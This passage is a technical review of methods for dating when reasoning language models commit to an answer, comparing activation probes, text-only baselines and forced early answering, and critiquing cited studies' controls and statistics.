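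A probe could be overconfident early in the trace and underconfident late, yet look well calibrated across all prefixes because the errors cancel out. The early prefixes matter most for determining when the model decided, so they need a separate calibration curve. It is also not entirely clear which answer the calibration is measured against, because Boppana and colleagues describe the probe's confidence as tracking "forced answer accuracy", and a forced answer can differ from the final one.

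### Three things a probe can predict

Suppose the right answer to a question is C, and a model partway through its trace leans towards A but will eventually answer B. A probe for the final answer should output B, a probe for correctness should predict that the answer will be wrong, and a probe for the stage of the reasoning should classify the current guess as temporary. Each probe needs different training labels and supports a different conclusion, though writers sometimes describe success at any of these tasks as the model "knowing" its answer.

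Questions that a model answers incorrectly can show whether a final-answer probe predicts the model's answer or the correct one. Han and colleagues looked at 102 questions that Qwen3-8B had answered incorrectly. Their probe predicted the model's wrong letter 79.8% of the time and the correct letter 11.5% of the time, so it had clearly learned to predict the model's answer.

Probes that predict whether a model's answer will be correct have produced some of the signals that seem to appear earliest. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) had two 8-billion-parameter models solve 1,500 competition mathematics problems, half easy and half hard. After only four tokens of reasoning, a linear probe made this prediction with an AUC of 0.84 and an accuracy of 76%. David interprets this as an early "self-assessment" by the model.

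Much of that could be the difficulty of the problem. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. A probe that could only tell the two groups apart, and predicted success on every easy problem, would be right

$$\frac{85.1+(100-32.1)}{2}=76.5$$

percent of the time, with an AUC of about 0.77. The comparison methods were the length of the text and the spread of the next-token probabilities, neither of which is a good measure of difficulty after four tokens. The probe did pick up something more, since it reached an AUC of 0.77 among the easy problems alone and 0.72 among the hard ones, though each group still mixed two levels of difficulty. David also stopped every trace at 512 tokens, a length that 566 of the 1,500 reached. A model that runs out of room before answering can hardly be right, so the label may partly record how long the solution was.

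*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result on 89 traces from a small Qwen model. The probe had an AUC of 0.787 after the first step and 0.800 at the end of the trace. The paper takes this to mean that the model "knows" from the first step whether it will succeed. But a probe that mainly detects how hard the question is would also be expected to have a nearly constant AUC, because difficulty doesn't change as the model reasons.

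*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this alternative by adding question difficulty to the baseline. Early in the reasoning, the activations added little to this baseline's predictions across different questions, but they still helped to tell correct from incorrect answers to the same question, where difficulty is the same. Comparing several traces of one question is therefore a much better test of a correctness probe than comparing traces of different questions.

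Even a sound correctness probe doesn't show when the model decided on its answer. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that a label recording only whether the final answer was right doesn't show where a failed trace went wrong. One of its alternatives is to train the probe on the share of sampled continuations from each prefix that reach a correct answer, which can change from step to step. Training on the share that reach the most common answer would instead directly target whether the answer is settled, but it would require sampling many continuations for every training prefix.

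Scalena and colleagues trained probes to detect the commitment boundary, labelling each sentence by its stage of reasoning as no guess, a temporary guess or a final guess. The labels come from forced answers. A confident forced answer counts as temporary if it differs from the answer after the full trace, and as final if it matches. Any bias in forcing answers therefore carries over to the probe, as they acknowledge. The probe reads the last token of each sentence within a window of recent sentences, because reading the whole trace could let it learn the position in the trace instead of the stage. Using the last token worked better than averaging over all the tokens.

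### Costs and limits

A trained probe takes almost no extra computation to run, because the model computes the activations anyway and software can update the attention probe's sums with five dot products for each new token, one for $q$ and one for each of the four letters. The probe can therefore give a probability at every token without altering the trace, whereas forcing an answer would require inserted text and an extra run of the model each time. This makes the probability a practical signal for stopping the reasoning early. It also shows gradual changes that a single predicted letter would hide. But it measures the probe's confidence, and *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* cautions that the model's own output may favour another answer at that point.

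Training a probe takes more resources than running it. For GPT-OSS 120B, which has 103,680 activation numbers per token, storing every layer for 5,280 traces of 1,000 tokens each would take about 1.1 terabytes at two bytes per number. Each new model needs its own probe, because a direction that represents the answer B in one model's activations has no particular meaning in another's. Outsiders can't train probes on models whose developers release neither the weights nor the activations.

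The fixed set of options is a harder limitation to overcome. A probe with four outputs can only choose among A, B, C and D, so it can't identify the number that solves an equation or the file an AI agent is about to delete. Correctness and stage probes avoid this problem because their labels are the same for every question, but they don't identify the answer itself. A researcher who wants to know which answer the model is likely to give still has to get it from the text or ask the model.

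## Telling a final answer apart from the next word and from the question

A probe that accurately predicts a model's final answer may only be detecting the next few words, because just before a model names an option, its activations have to contain the information needed to write that name. The probe may also be relying on cues in the question.

To test whether a probe is detecting the upcoming words rather than the final answer, researchers train a second probe to predict those words and compare the two probes at the same positions. A text-only baseline measures how well the answer can be predicted from the question alone.

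### The option the model is about to name

Han and colleagues use the term "imminent mention" for the candidate answer that a model is about to write. They first looked for it in a synthetic task, DecisionDepth, where a model follows a short chain of rules to pick one of several candidates. Each candidate appears once in the problem, in the same role and at a random place, so no surface feature identifies the answer. Their main model was Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-4B. They switched off its reasoning mode and prompted it to write out its working. Of its 1,040 solutions, 98.7% were correct.

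The final answer became readable only at the last moment. Sixteen tokens before the conclusion first named the answer, a probe on a single token was right 18.2% of the time, which is about chance. Its accuracy was 39.3% four tokens before the name and 85.7% one token before, and two tokens after it had dropped back to 38.9%. If every token held a lasting record of the decision, accuracy wouldn't fall once the model had written the answer. (A single-token probe could still miss a decision stored at some earlier token.)

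Separating the final answer from the next mention requires positions where the two differ. Han and colleagues searched each correct solution for the first wrong candidate that the model named before naming the right one, and took the activations at the token just before that candidate. This gave 353 positions, one per problem. They then trained two small probes of the same kind on these activations, one to predict the coming mention $M$ and one to predict the final answer $F$.

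The two probes have different chance levels. With $K$ candidates, a blind guess at $F$ is right with probability $1/K$. The coming mention can't be the final answer, because of how Han and colleagues chose the positions, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the final answer would find $M$ with probability $1/(K-1)$. They subtract each chance level, or null, from the matching accuracy and call the difference the emission gap:

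$$\Delta_{\text{emit}}=\left[\text{Acc}(M)-\mathbb{E}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{K-1}\right)\right]-\left[\text{Acc}(F)-\mathbb{E}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{K}\right)\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over problems, which don't all have the same number of candidates. For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the coming mention was right 96.6% of the time, 73.2 points above its null of 23.4%. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, 3.5 points above its null of 18.6%. The gap between these two excesses is about 70 points (0.696 from the unrounded figures).

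So at these positions the activations strongly indicate what the model will write next but barely indicate its final answer. If researchers train a probe to predict the final answer at all positions, including the many where the model is about to write that answer, the probe can score well by learning to detect which answer the model will mention next.

The 3.5-point excess may still be real. With 353 problems, the standard error is 2.1 points, so the excess is 1.7 standard errors, and Han and colleagues required 3 to call an answer readable. The same excess on about 1,100 problems would have passed. The final answer did pass on a broader set of 883 positions, at 4.5 points above its null, though some of those positions came after the model had already named the right answer. Both results are compatible with a weak signal for the final answer.

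Their use of the last layer, which has to produce the next token, did not explain the gap. At layers 20, 24 and 28, the probe identified the coming mention at least 90% of the time, while its accuracy on the final answer stayed near chance. At layer 16, neither was readable. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern on the synthetic task, with a gap of 57.5 points. On a public set of logic puzzles about the order of objects, Qwen3.5-4B had a gap of 51.1 points, but that figure includes positions after the answer's first mention because only 61 puzzles had a suitable position before it.

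### The opposite result on MMLU

Han and colleagues then ran the two-target comparison on a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, answering MMLU questions, and the order of the two probes reversed. The final-answer probe beat a constant guess of the most common letter by 62.8 points at layer 22 and 57.6 at layer 31, while the next-mention probe beat it by 23.0 and 17.3. The team had fixed the rules for this run before generating its data, and every validity check passed.

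The final-answer probe was already 40.2 points above its baseline at positions where the trace had not yet mentioned any option letter, so it wasn't just repeating the text. Copying the most recently mentioned letter would have beaten the baseline by only 17.5 points.

The sizes of the two leads are harder to compare, because the final answer stays the same throughout a trace while the next mention keeps changing. Guessing the best single letter for each question could get every final answer right, but at most 57.7% of the next mentions. Han and colleagues divided each lead by the largest lead possible and got 87% for the final answer and 32% for the next mention. The lead for the final answer is still larger, but this adjustment doesn't remove the difference in difficulty.

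Almost everything else differed between the two experiments too:

| | Synthetic task | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3-8B |
| Text | Working requested in the prompt | Reasoning trace |
| Positions | Token just before a wrong candidate's first mention | Every position where the next letter named within 64 tokens differs from the final answer |
| Probe | Small probe on one token | Attention probe on the whole prefix |
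| Traces used | Correct only | Correct and incorrect |
| Next mention above its baseline | 73.2 points | 23.0 points |
| Final answer above its baseline | 3.5 points | 62.8 points |

Han and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the model from that of the task by running both models on both tasks with the attention probe. Neither run on the synthetic task gave usable results, because the probes for the next mention didn't train properly. On MMLU, the results for Qwen3.5-4B also favoured the final answer, by 35.6 points at the shallower of two layers. They class this run as exploratory because they wrote its rules after some of its training checks had failed. At the deeper layer, the one training run of three whose final-answer probe had failed to improve gave the opposite order.

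The exploratory run suggests that the change of model isn't the main cause, because Qwen3.5-4B produced both orders. The task is a more likely cause. Llama-3.1-8B scored at chance on the synthetic problems when it had to answer without any working, so there was probably no answer to read before the working was done, whereas models can often answer MMLU questions from memory. The attention probe may also have made a difference, because it reads the whole prefix. Nobody has varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so the cause remains unknown.

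Researchers measuring when a model decided therefore need to compare a high score for predicting the final answer with the score for predicting the next answer the model mentions. On the synthetic task, this comparison would have shown that the probe was misleading. On MMLU, the final-answer signal remains after the comparison, though something other than the next mention could still be producing it.

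### When a probe finds nothing

A low score can mean that the information is absent, or that the probe couldn't find it. Planting a signal is one way to tell these apart. Han and colleagues added the vector of the correct candidate to each activation at a chosen strength, then trained the final-answer probe again:

| Strength of planted signal | Accuracy for the final answer, Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|
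| 1 | 97.5% |
| 0.1 | 31.7% |
| 0.03 | 24.9% |
| none | 22.1% |

The probe could therefore detect a fairly weak signal of this kind, and the model's own signal was weaker than the weakest one planted. But the model may represent its answer in another form that the probe reads poorly. On the logic puzzles, the probe missed even the signal of strength 0.1, scoring 17.7% against a null of 17.3%, so its low score for the final answer there shows very little.

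Han and colleagues ran their capacity test only on activations from before the working began. In that test, larger classifiers memorised more training answers but predicted new ones no better. Whether a larger probe would find the final answer just before the model mentions a wrong candidate is still unknown.

Shuffling the labels tests for the opposite mistake, a high score for the wrong reason. The researcher trains the probe on labels shuffled between problems and scores it against the true ones. On the synthetic task, the next-mention probe trained this way scored 14.4%, below its null. The check failed in an earlier run with the 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, where a probe trained on shuffled labels still scored 42.6% when guessing should have given about 33%. Models tend to discuss the options in order, so some letters are more common as next mentions,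 and a probe can benefit from this without using anything specific to the trace. With 42.6% as the null, the gap in that run shrinks from 42.2 points to 33.2. Han and colleagues don't count the run as evidence, which is reasonable because they had set the rule in advance.

They abandoned two more runs before the one with Qwen3-8B. In the distilled model, a check with permuted labels failed again. Llama-3.1-8B went through the options from A to D and then stated its conclusion without a letter, so the next letter it mentioned reflected alphabetical order, not a choice.

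The failed runs on the synthetic task are the clearest example of why a bad probe doesn't show that information is missing from the activations. With Qwen3.5-4B, only 2 of the 12 attention probes for the next mention lowered their training loss. With Qwen3-8B, these probes ended training with losses between 1.80 and 1.91, while uniform guessing gives about 1.79. The information was very likely there, and the training procedure failed to find it. On the same task, the small probe had predicted the next mention from Qwen3.5-4B's activations 96.6% of the time, though at more carefully chosen positions and with the reasoning mode off. Han and colleagues computed no accuracies for the Qwen3-8B run because a probe that hasn't learned its training examples shouldn't get a score.

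Their interventions leave the causal question open. They tried pushing the activations in the direction that the probe associated with another candidate. To check that this method worked, they applied it where the model writes its answer, but it changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from it. They also replaced the whole activation vector with one from just before a mention of another candidate. The model then named that candidate 70.0% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The eventual answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no replacement. The change in the next word was almost inevitable, because the vector has to contain what the later layers need to write it. The stability of the final answer is more interesting, but they had not decided beforehand how small a change would count as no effect.

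### What the text alone predicts

The usual text-only baseline is a simple linear classifier that predicts the label from a text's TF-IDF features, which are word counts weighted towards words that are rare across the collection. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) scores both this classifier and a constant guess of the most common label. It subtracts the higher of these two scores from the probe's score and counts only the remainder as evidence of information inside the model.

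For some labels, activations can add very little to what word patterns already reveal. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word patterns alone detected toxic text and jailbreak attempts with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.98. But activations were 13 points better than word patterns at classifying text as positive or negative.

In *Why2Speak*, Qwen3-8B follows a group conversation and has to decide whether to step in, for example to correct a mistake, or to stay silent. The probe stayed close to the text-only baseline, a TF-IDF classifier that saw only the conversation, until the last quarter of the reasoning. Just before the reasoning began, the probe had an AUC of 0.664, against 0.631 for the baseline. Most of the probe's score therefore seems predictable from the conversation alone, so the score by itself is weak evidence that the model was already leaning towards speaking or silence.

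In *Why2Speak*, many examples that called for silence came from ordinary background dialogue, while those that called for speaking came from specially written scenarios. A probe could therefore have seemed to predict the decision just by telling the two kinds of dialogue apart. *Why2Speak* reports that the early signal fell close to the text baseline when each comparison was limited to one family of scenarios.

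A low score early on means little unless the probe can detect a decision at that position. *Why2Speak* checks this with a version of the same model fine-tuned to give its decision at once, with no reasoning. In that version, the probe could read the decision at the end of the prompt with an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text. So probes of this type can detect a decision before any reasoning, at least in a model that is about to state it.

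That qualification also applies to the late rise. At the end of the reasoning the model is about to write its decision, so the probe can't separate the final decision from the imminent mention of it. The text baseline also received only the conversation, not the reasoning, which by the end may well have stated the decision in plain words. To show that the activations revealed the decision before the text did, one would have to give the baseline the reasoning up to the same point.

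The early reasoning already moved the model towards its eventual decision during the flat stretch before the rise. When the reasoning stopped halfway, where the probe could barely beat the text baseline, 27.7% of decisions differed from those made after the full reasoning. When neutral filler of the same length replaced this partial reasoning, 40.3% differed.

The result also varies with the form of the conversation. In full conversations, the activations before reasoning began held a modest signal beyond the text, unlike in the three-line extracts used for most of the analysis. A probe trained on the extracts performed close to chance on the full conversations.

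Word counts are a weak baseline, and a stronger one can change the conclusion. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used a probe to predict whether a model was sensitive to misleading shortcuts in physics problems. The probe's AUC was 0.11 higher than that of TF-IDF, but only 0.033 higher than that of a predictor based on the spread of the model's own next-token probabilities, with an interval from −0.074 to 0.141. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted whether the answer would be correct about as well as a language model fine-tuned to read the same tokens. Much of what the probe found was therefore also in the visible text, though a bag-of-words baseline might well have missed it.

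### Easy recall questions

The best-known claim of early decoding comes from Boppana and colleagues, who report that their probes could predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers on MMLU-Redux better than chance before the reasoning had begun, "as the question is being asked". They report no text-only baseline, and their two controls, a linear probe and random labels, don't show how much of the probes' success comes from the question.

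Before the reasoning starts, a model's activations depend only on the prompt, so anyone who knows how the model works could in principle predict from the question everything a probe finds there. A baseline can still show how much of the computation needed to predict the answer the model has already done.

TF-IDF would probably do badly on MMLU, because word counts don't contain facts such as which treaty ended a war. If it scored near chance and the probe scored far above it, the model would have to have retrieved something useful by the end of the question, and crude cues in the wording of the options couldn't explain the probe's accuracy. A language model that answers directly from the question is a much stronger baseline. On easy questions it may predict DeepSeek-R1's answers nearly as well as the probe does, because both models have learned the facts.

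Suppose (with invented figures) that this second model gives the same letter as the first model's final answer on 840 of 1,000 questions. Two probes, both applied before the reasoning, each predict 850 of the final answers:

| | Correct where the second model agrees (840 questions) | Correct where it disagrees (160 questions) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe 1 | 830 | 20 | 850 |
| Probe 2 | 760 | 90 | 850 |

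Overall, both probes beat the second model by one point. But Probe 1 is nearly useless on the 160 questions where the first model's answer differs from the one a well-informed reader would expect. Probe 2 gets 90 of them right, compared with about 40 for random guessing, so it must be reading something specific to the first model.

Questions that the model gets wrong allow a similar test on real data. On these questions, the final-answer probe on Qwen3-8B usually predicted the model's own wrong letter, which a predictor that knew only the right answer would not have done. However, this result averages over the whole trace, including late positions where the text may already have favoured the wrong letter. To show that the answer can be decoded early, researchers would need the same count at the first step and a baseline that could pick up popular misconceptions.

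The early signal may also represent something less specific than an answer. Cox and colleagues suggest that their probes detect general concepts such as "impossible" rather than a representation of "my answer is A". Such a concept settles a yes-or-no question once the model has applied it to that question. Their probes were much weaker on logical deduction, where the AUC before reasoning ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 and writing out the reasoning generally helped the models most. Han and colleagues looked for the eventual letter at a single position in MMLU prompts, but their probe's accuracy was 26.6%, below the 27.6% from always guessing the most common letter. The same probe had reached 88.2% on a signal planted at a tenth of full strength. It was far smaller than the attention probe and saw only one position, so this result doesn't contradict Boppana and colleagues, but it shows that not every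 probe can detect the early signal.

Once the reasoning is under way, researchers can compare several traces for the same question that end in different answer letters. A baseline given only the question must make the same prediction for all of them. If a probe at step 10 correctly predicts which trace will end in B and which in C, it must be using information that arose after the question. A baseline given the first ten steps can then show whether that information is already in the text.

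## Forced answering and the point at which the answer stops changing

Researchers can also stop a model partway through its reasoning and ask for its answer. This takes no training data, and it works for numbers, search queries and tool calls as well as option letters. Stopping the same trace at different points gives a series of forced answers, and the main difficulty is choosing which point in the series to call the decision.

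### The procedure

The researcher lets the model finish its trace and give its final answer, then goes back and does the following for every number of steps $i$ from 0 to $n$:

1. Keep the question and the first $i$ steps of the trace, and delete the rest.
2. Add the end-of-thinking marker.
3. Add an answer prefix, the opening of an answer, so that the next token has to begin the answer itself.
4. Read the probabilities of the options, or let the model write a short output.

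The result is a series of answers $A_0, A_1, \dots, A_n$, where $A_0$ is the answer with no reasoning and $A_n$ is the answer after the full trace. Each interruption happens on a copy of the trace, so the original does not change.

The answer prefix depends on the task. For multiple-choice questions, Datta and colleagues told the model to answer in a fixed data format and ended the prefix just before the letter. For choosing a tool, they used the opening of a tool call, up to the tool's name. They kept only numeric problems whose correct answer is a single token, so that one set of next-token probabilities covers the whole answer. Scalena and colleagues instead let the model write up to 64 tokens, taking the most likely token each time, and compared the results with a mathematics library, so that 3/2 and 1.5 count as the same answer. For search queries, Datta and colleagues had the model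 sample tokens at random. Two forced answers from the same prefix can then differ, so some apparent changes between steps may come from the sampling.

At the end of the trace, the forced answer should match the one the model gave on its own. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, it matched in all 1,276 decisions. That experiment needed 98,310 forced answers, or about 77 per decision, which shows why researchers mostly use the method to study finished traces.

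### Origin

The method is older than today's reasoning models. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) called it "early answering" in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used it to test whether the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic assistant was post hoc, meaning written after the conclusion was already fixed. They prompted the model to think step by step on eight multiple-choice tests and sampled 100 chains of thought per question. They then cut each chain after every sentence, asked for "the single, most likely answer", and counted how often it matched the answer after the full chain.

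The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, and less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Lanham and colleagues summarised each test in one number by plotting the share of matching answers against the fraction of the chain kept, then measuring the area above the curve. The area is 0 if every cut gives the same answer as the full chain. It was 0.44 for AQuA, 0.12 for MMLU and 0.02 for the easiest science set.

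The low scores may have a simpler explanation than post-hoc reasoning. On the easiest science set, the model got 96% of the questions right with the chain and 96% without it. Both answers must therefore be right, and so the same, on at least $96+96-100=92$ percent of the questions, whether or not the model uses its reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024), which repeated the measurement on three families of open models, raises the related possibility that larger models' weights already contain the knowledge that appears in their reasoning.

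Lanham and colleagues also put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue reasoning from there. On all eight tests, this changed more answers than cutting the chain did. On MMLU, the area was 0.21, compared with 0.12 for cutting the chain. So a model may not need the rest of its reasoning to reach an answer, but bad reasoning can still change that answer.

Their chains averaged only four sentences, enough to test whether the reasoning affects the answer but too few to measure precisely when the model decided. The much longer traces of reasoning models made that measurement practical.

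### Several decision times from one series

Suppose that a model's forced answers to a four-option question are B, C, A, C, C, C, and that the answer after the full trace is therefore C. The probabilities here are invented:

| Steps kept | Forced answer | Its probability | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | 0.40 | |
| 1 | C | 0.45 | +0.05 |
| 2 | A | 0.55 | +0.10 |
| 3 | C | 0.50 | −0.05 |
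| 4 | C | 0.90 | +0.40 |
| 5 | C | 0.95 | +0.05 |

The first match with the final answer comes at step 1:

$$\min\{i : A_i = A_n\}$$

This rule tends to date the decision too early, because a guess can match the final answer by luck. If a model guessed independently and at random among four options at each of five steps, the probability of at least one match would be $1-0.75^5$, or about 76%. Asking at more steps would raise that probability.

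The first match that lasts, which is Dalton's rule with the final answer in place of the correct one, comes at step 3:

$$\min\{i : A_j = A_n \text{ for every } j \ge i\}$$

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* uses this rule, and Datta and colleagues in effect use it too, since they look for the last step at which the answer changes. The rule has the opposite weakness, because one stray answer late in the trace moves the measured decision point to just after it. Stray answers are common. On multiple-choice and numeric questions, Datta and colleagues counted roughly three brief flips per trace, in which the answer changed and changed back within a few sentences.

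They therefore also report a smoothed series, which accepts a new answer only once the model has given it $k$ times in a row. With $k=2$, the example becomes B, B, B, B, C, C, and the decision moves to step 4. Smoothing delays a real change by $k-1$ steps, but it can move the decision much earlier by removing a late flip. In Qwen3-4B's multiple-choice traces, smoothing raised the average number of tokens after the last change from 555 to 867.

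The largest jump in confidence also comes at step 4, when the probability of C rises from 0.50 to 0.90. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) uses another rule, under which a model commits once one answer's probability rises above a threshold and stays above it to the end. In this example, a threshold of 0.6 puts the decision at step 4, but a threshold of 0.97 gives no decision time.

### The commitment boundary

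Scalena and colleagues built their analysis on the largest jump. They forced answers after every sentence in traces from three open-weight models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's gemma-4-26B. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond, two sets of competition mathematics problems (MATH-500 and the harder AIME 2025) and a set of logic puzzles called ZebraLogic. Let $X_i$ be the text the model sees when it has to answer after $i$ sentences. The step confidence is the probability of the most likely first token $a$ of the answer,

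$$p_i=\max_a P(a\mid X_i)$$

and the commitment boundary $i^*$ is the sentence that raises it most:

$$\Delta_i=p_i-p_{i-1},\qquad i^*=\underset{1\le i\le n}{\arg\max}\;\Delta_i$$

They also use a threshold halfway between the confidence without reasoning and the confidence after the full trace:

$$\tau=p_0+\tfrac12(p_n-p_0)$$

A forced answer counts as a guess, temporary or final, only if its confidence is above $\tau$. In the example, $\tau=0.40+0.5\times0.55=0.675$. None of the forced answers at steps 0 to 3 has confidence above this threshold, so none counts as a guess, even though two of them matched the final answer.

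Across 3,119 traces of gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest jump in confidence was a median of 4.6 times as large as the second largest. Most confidence values were close to either the starting level or the final level. The forced answer therefore usually became firm at a single sentence, so it is meaningful to say where the change happened. If confidence rose evenly, one sentence would still have the largest jump, but its position would be nearly arbitrary.

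The boundary's average position varied mainly with the model. Gemma-4 reached it after 13–23% of the tokens, depending on the question set, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Openers such as "wait" and "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it, so a reader can't locate the boundary by looking for signs of hesitation. Some traces contained confident temporary guesses before the boundary. On MATH-500, these traces averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for traces that went straight to the final answer.

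Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary "epiphenomenal" because it hardly affects the forced answer. They caution that this text may serve other purposes, and that the demand for an answer may itself cause the model to settle on one.

### Testing the boundary

The position figures apply only to a selected group of traces, because Scalena and colleagues dropped those in which the model already answered correctly without reasoning and those in which the full reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. The model was most likely to have had its answer from the start in the traces they dropped. Datta and colleagues found that in 50–56% of gpt-oss-20b's traces on multiple-choice questions, the forced answer never changed, and many of those traces would fall outside Scalena and colleagues' sample. If a model had its answer from the start in half of its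 traces and reached it halfway through in the other half, the average position would be 25% over all traces, but 50% if the first group were excluded.

Dropping the traces that were right without reasoning removes many of the easiest cases. This selection may also explain why the model mattered more than question difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues found more performative reasoning on easy questions.

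Scalena and colleagues also dropped some traces because $p_i$ is based only on the first token of an answer. If the final answer is 49 and the model is about to write 420, both may start with the token "4", and $p_i$ can't distinguish confidence in one from confidence in the other. About 9% of traces had such a collision, but for gemma-4 on AIME 2025 the share was 57% of 90 traces, which leaves only 39. They explain that gemma-4 often produces intermediate numbers that begin with the same token as the final answer, so this filter removes traces in which the model was still trying out other numbers.

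Another problem is that $p_i$ measures confidence in whichever answer is ahead at the time. Suppose the model in the example had given A a probability of 0.90 at step 2 and C only 0.05. The largest jump would then be from 0.45 to 0.90 at step 2, so the boundary would fall where the model favoured an answer it later abandoned. Tracking only the probability of C, the final answer, would put the boundary at step 3, where that probability rises from 0.05 to 0.50. However, an appendix to the paper describes $p_i$ as the probability of the final answer's first token, so it isn't certain which version produced the results. In the AIME 2025 traces kept for the corruption test, at least, the prefix up to the boundary always produced the final answer.

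Like $k^*$, the boundary can be identified only after the trace ends, because the largest jump could come at any point and $\tau$ depends on the final confidence. While the model is still writing, a jump from 0.3 to 0.7 may be the boundary, or a larger jump may follow.

In the corruption test, altering numbers before the boundary changed far more answers than altering them after it. But the two conditions differ in more than the place of the damage:

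| | Text up to the boundary | Text after the boundary | Answers kept at 20% corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted before | Damaged | Deleted | 61% |
| Corrupted after | Intact | Damaged | 95% |

When the damage came after the boundary, the model still had the intact earlier text, which by definition was enough to produce the answer. When the damage came before it, the model had no later text in which it might have redone the calculation or detected the error. A fairer test would damage the earlier text and leave the later text in place. If the later text has no effect, the survival rate should stay near 61%. If the rate rises well above that, the checks after the boundary can repair mistakes and are not epiphenomenal. The existing result supports the narrower claim that the later text rarely overturns an answer when the reasoning behind it is intact.

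### Finding the boundary with a probe

Forcing an answer after every sentence takes too much computation for live use, so Scalena and colleagues trained stage probes on MATH-500 traces. They tested the probes on other MATH-500 questions and on the three remaining sets. A probe fires early if it signals a final guess before the boundary, and misses if it never signals one.

| Model | Questions | Detected at or shortly after the boundary | Fired early | Missed |
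|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | MATH-500 | 92% | 6% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Other sets | 69–97% | 3–20% | 0% |
| gemma-4 | MATH-500 | 62% | 16% | 25% |
| gemma-4 | Other sets | 98–99% | 0% | 1–2% |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Other sets | 78–98% | 0–21% | 0–2% |

These are good results for a probe that has to work on new kinds of question, although it found the exact sentence at most 27% of the time. The gemma-4 figures are odd because that probe did much worse on the questions it was trained for than on unfamiliar ones, and the paper's appendix lists 5% early and no misses for what should be the same probe on MATH-500. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-14B rows are the safer evidence.

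On MATH-500, ending gpt-oss-20b's reasoning when the probe first indicated a final guess saved 39% of the tokens but kept only 89% of the model's full accuracy. Waiting for five such indications in a row saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy. Using the first indication to date the model's decision would place the decision before the forced answer had stopped changing.

### Why one experiment finds early decisions and another late ones

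Datta and colleagues conclude that models decide early and explain later. For Qwen3-4B, they report that the forced answer changes in only 32% of cases, and that when it does, the model writes another 760 tokens on average after the last change. Dalton's addition experiment instead measured $k^*$, the point from which the forced answer stays correct. Few traces had reached it by halfway, and even at the 80% point, at most 44.4% had done so in any condition.

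The 32% is an average over very different tasks. Without smoothing, Qwen3-4B's results were:

| Task | Forced answer never changed | Share of tokens after the last change, where it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 41.3% |
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 35.7% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 64.7% |
| Numeric answer | 19.4% | 42.6% |

Choosing a tool hardly ever needed reasoning, and that task supplied 1,000 of the 3,500 traces. Weighted by the number of traces per task, the answer changed in about 37% of cases without smoothing and 31% with it, so the headline figure appears to be the smoothed one. On numeric problems alone, the answer changed in about 80% of traces, and the last change came on average a little past the middle. Many numeric answers were therefore not final by the halfway point either, so this result is much closer to Dalton's than the two conclusions suggest.

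A stable answer also doesn't mean that the reasoning was useless. Without any reasoning, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by 15 percentage points on multiple-choice problems and 60 on numeric problems. A stable answer can also be wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the forced answer never changed in 39.2% of traces, but only 5.2% of final answers were correct. At least a third of all traces therefore kept the same wrong answer throughout.

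Part of the remaining difference comes from the definitions. Datta and colleagues measure when the forced answer last changed, whether or not it was correct. Dalton's $k^*$ requires a correct answer, so a model that gives the same wrong answer throughout counts as decided from the start under Datta and colleagues' rule but as never decided under Dalton's. Dalton also doesn't smooth the series, so a single late error delays $k^*$. But Dalton left out checks where the model carried on calculating instead of answering, which can only make commitment look earlier.

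The definitions can't explain everything, though. In traces that ended in the correct sum, the correct answer and the final answer were the same, so both rules tracked the same answer. Dalton plotted those traces separately, and the forced answers were still wrong or unstable through much of the reasoning.

That suggests the task is the cause. In a related test on 100 shorter sums, two versions of Olmo-3 gave the right answer 98–99% of the time with no reasoning, only 17–22% of the time after the first two thirds of a written solution, and 89–96% of the time after the whole solution. A half-finished addition contains many numbers that aren't the answer. If the model is adding 4,728 and 3,165 and is forced to answer just after working out that the last two digits are 93, it may well write 93. Dalton suggests much the same explanation, and warns against concluding that the model has lost an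 answer it had before. This kind of error is less likely in a four-option question, because a partial result is seldom one of the permitted answers.

The models also differ. Datta and colleagues used reasoning models, in which the end-of-thinking marker separates the trace from the answer. Dalton used the Instruct versions of Olmo-3, which write their working as part of an ordinary reply, because the reasoning version wrote far too much on long sums. It may be harder for a model to treat an interruption in an ordinary reply as the end of its working.

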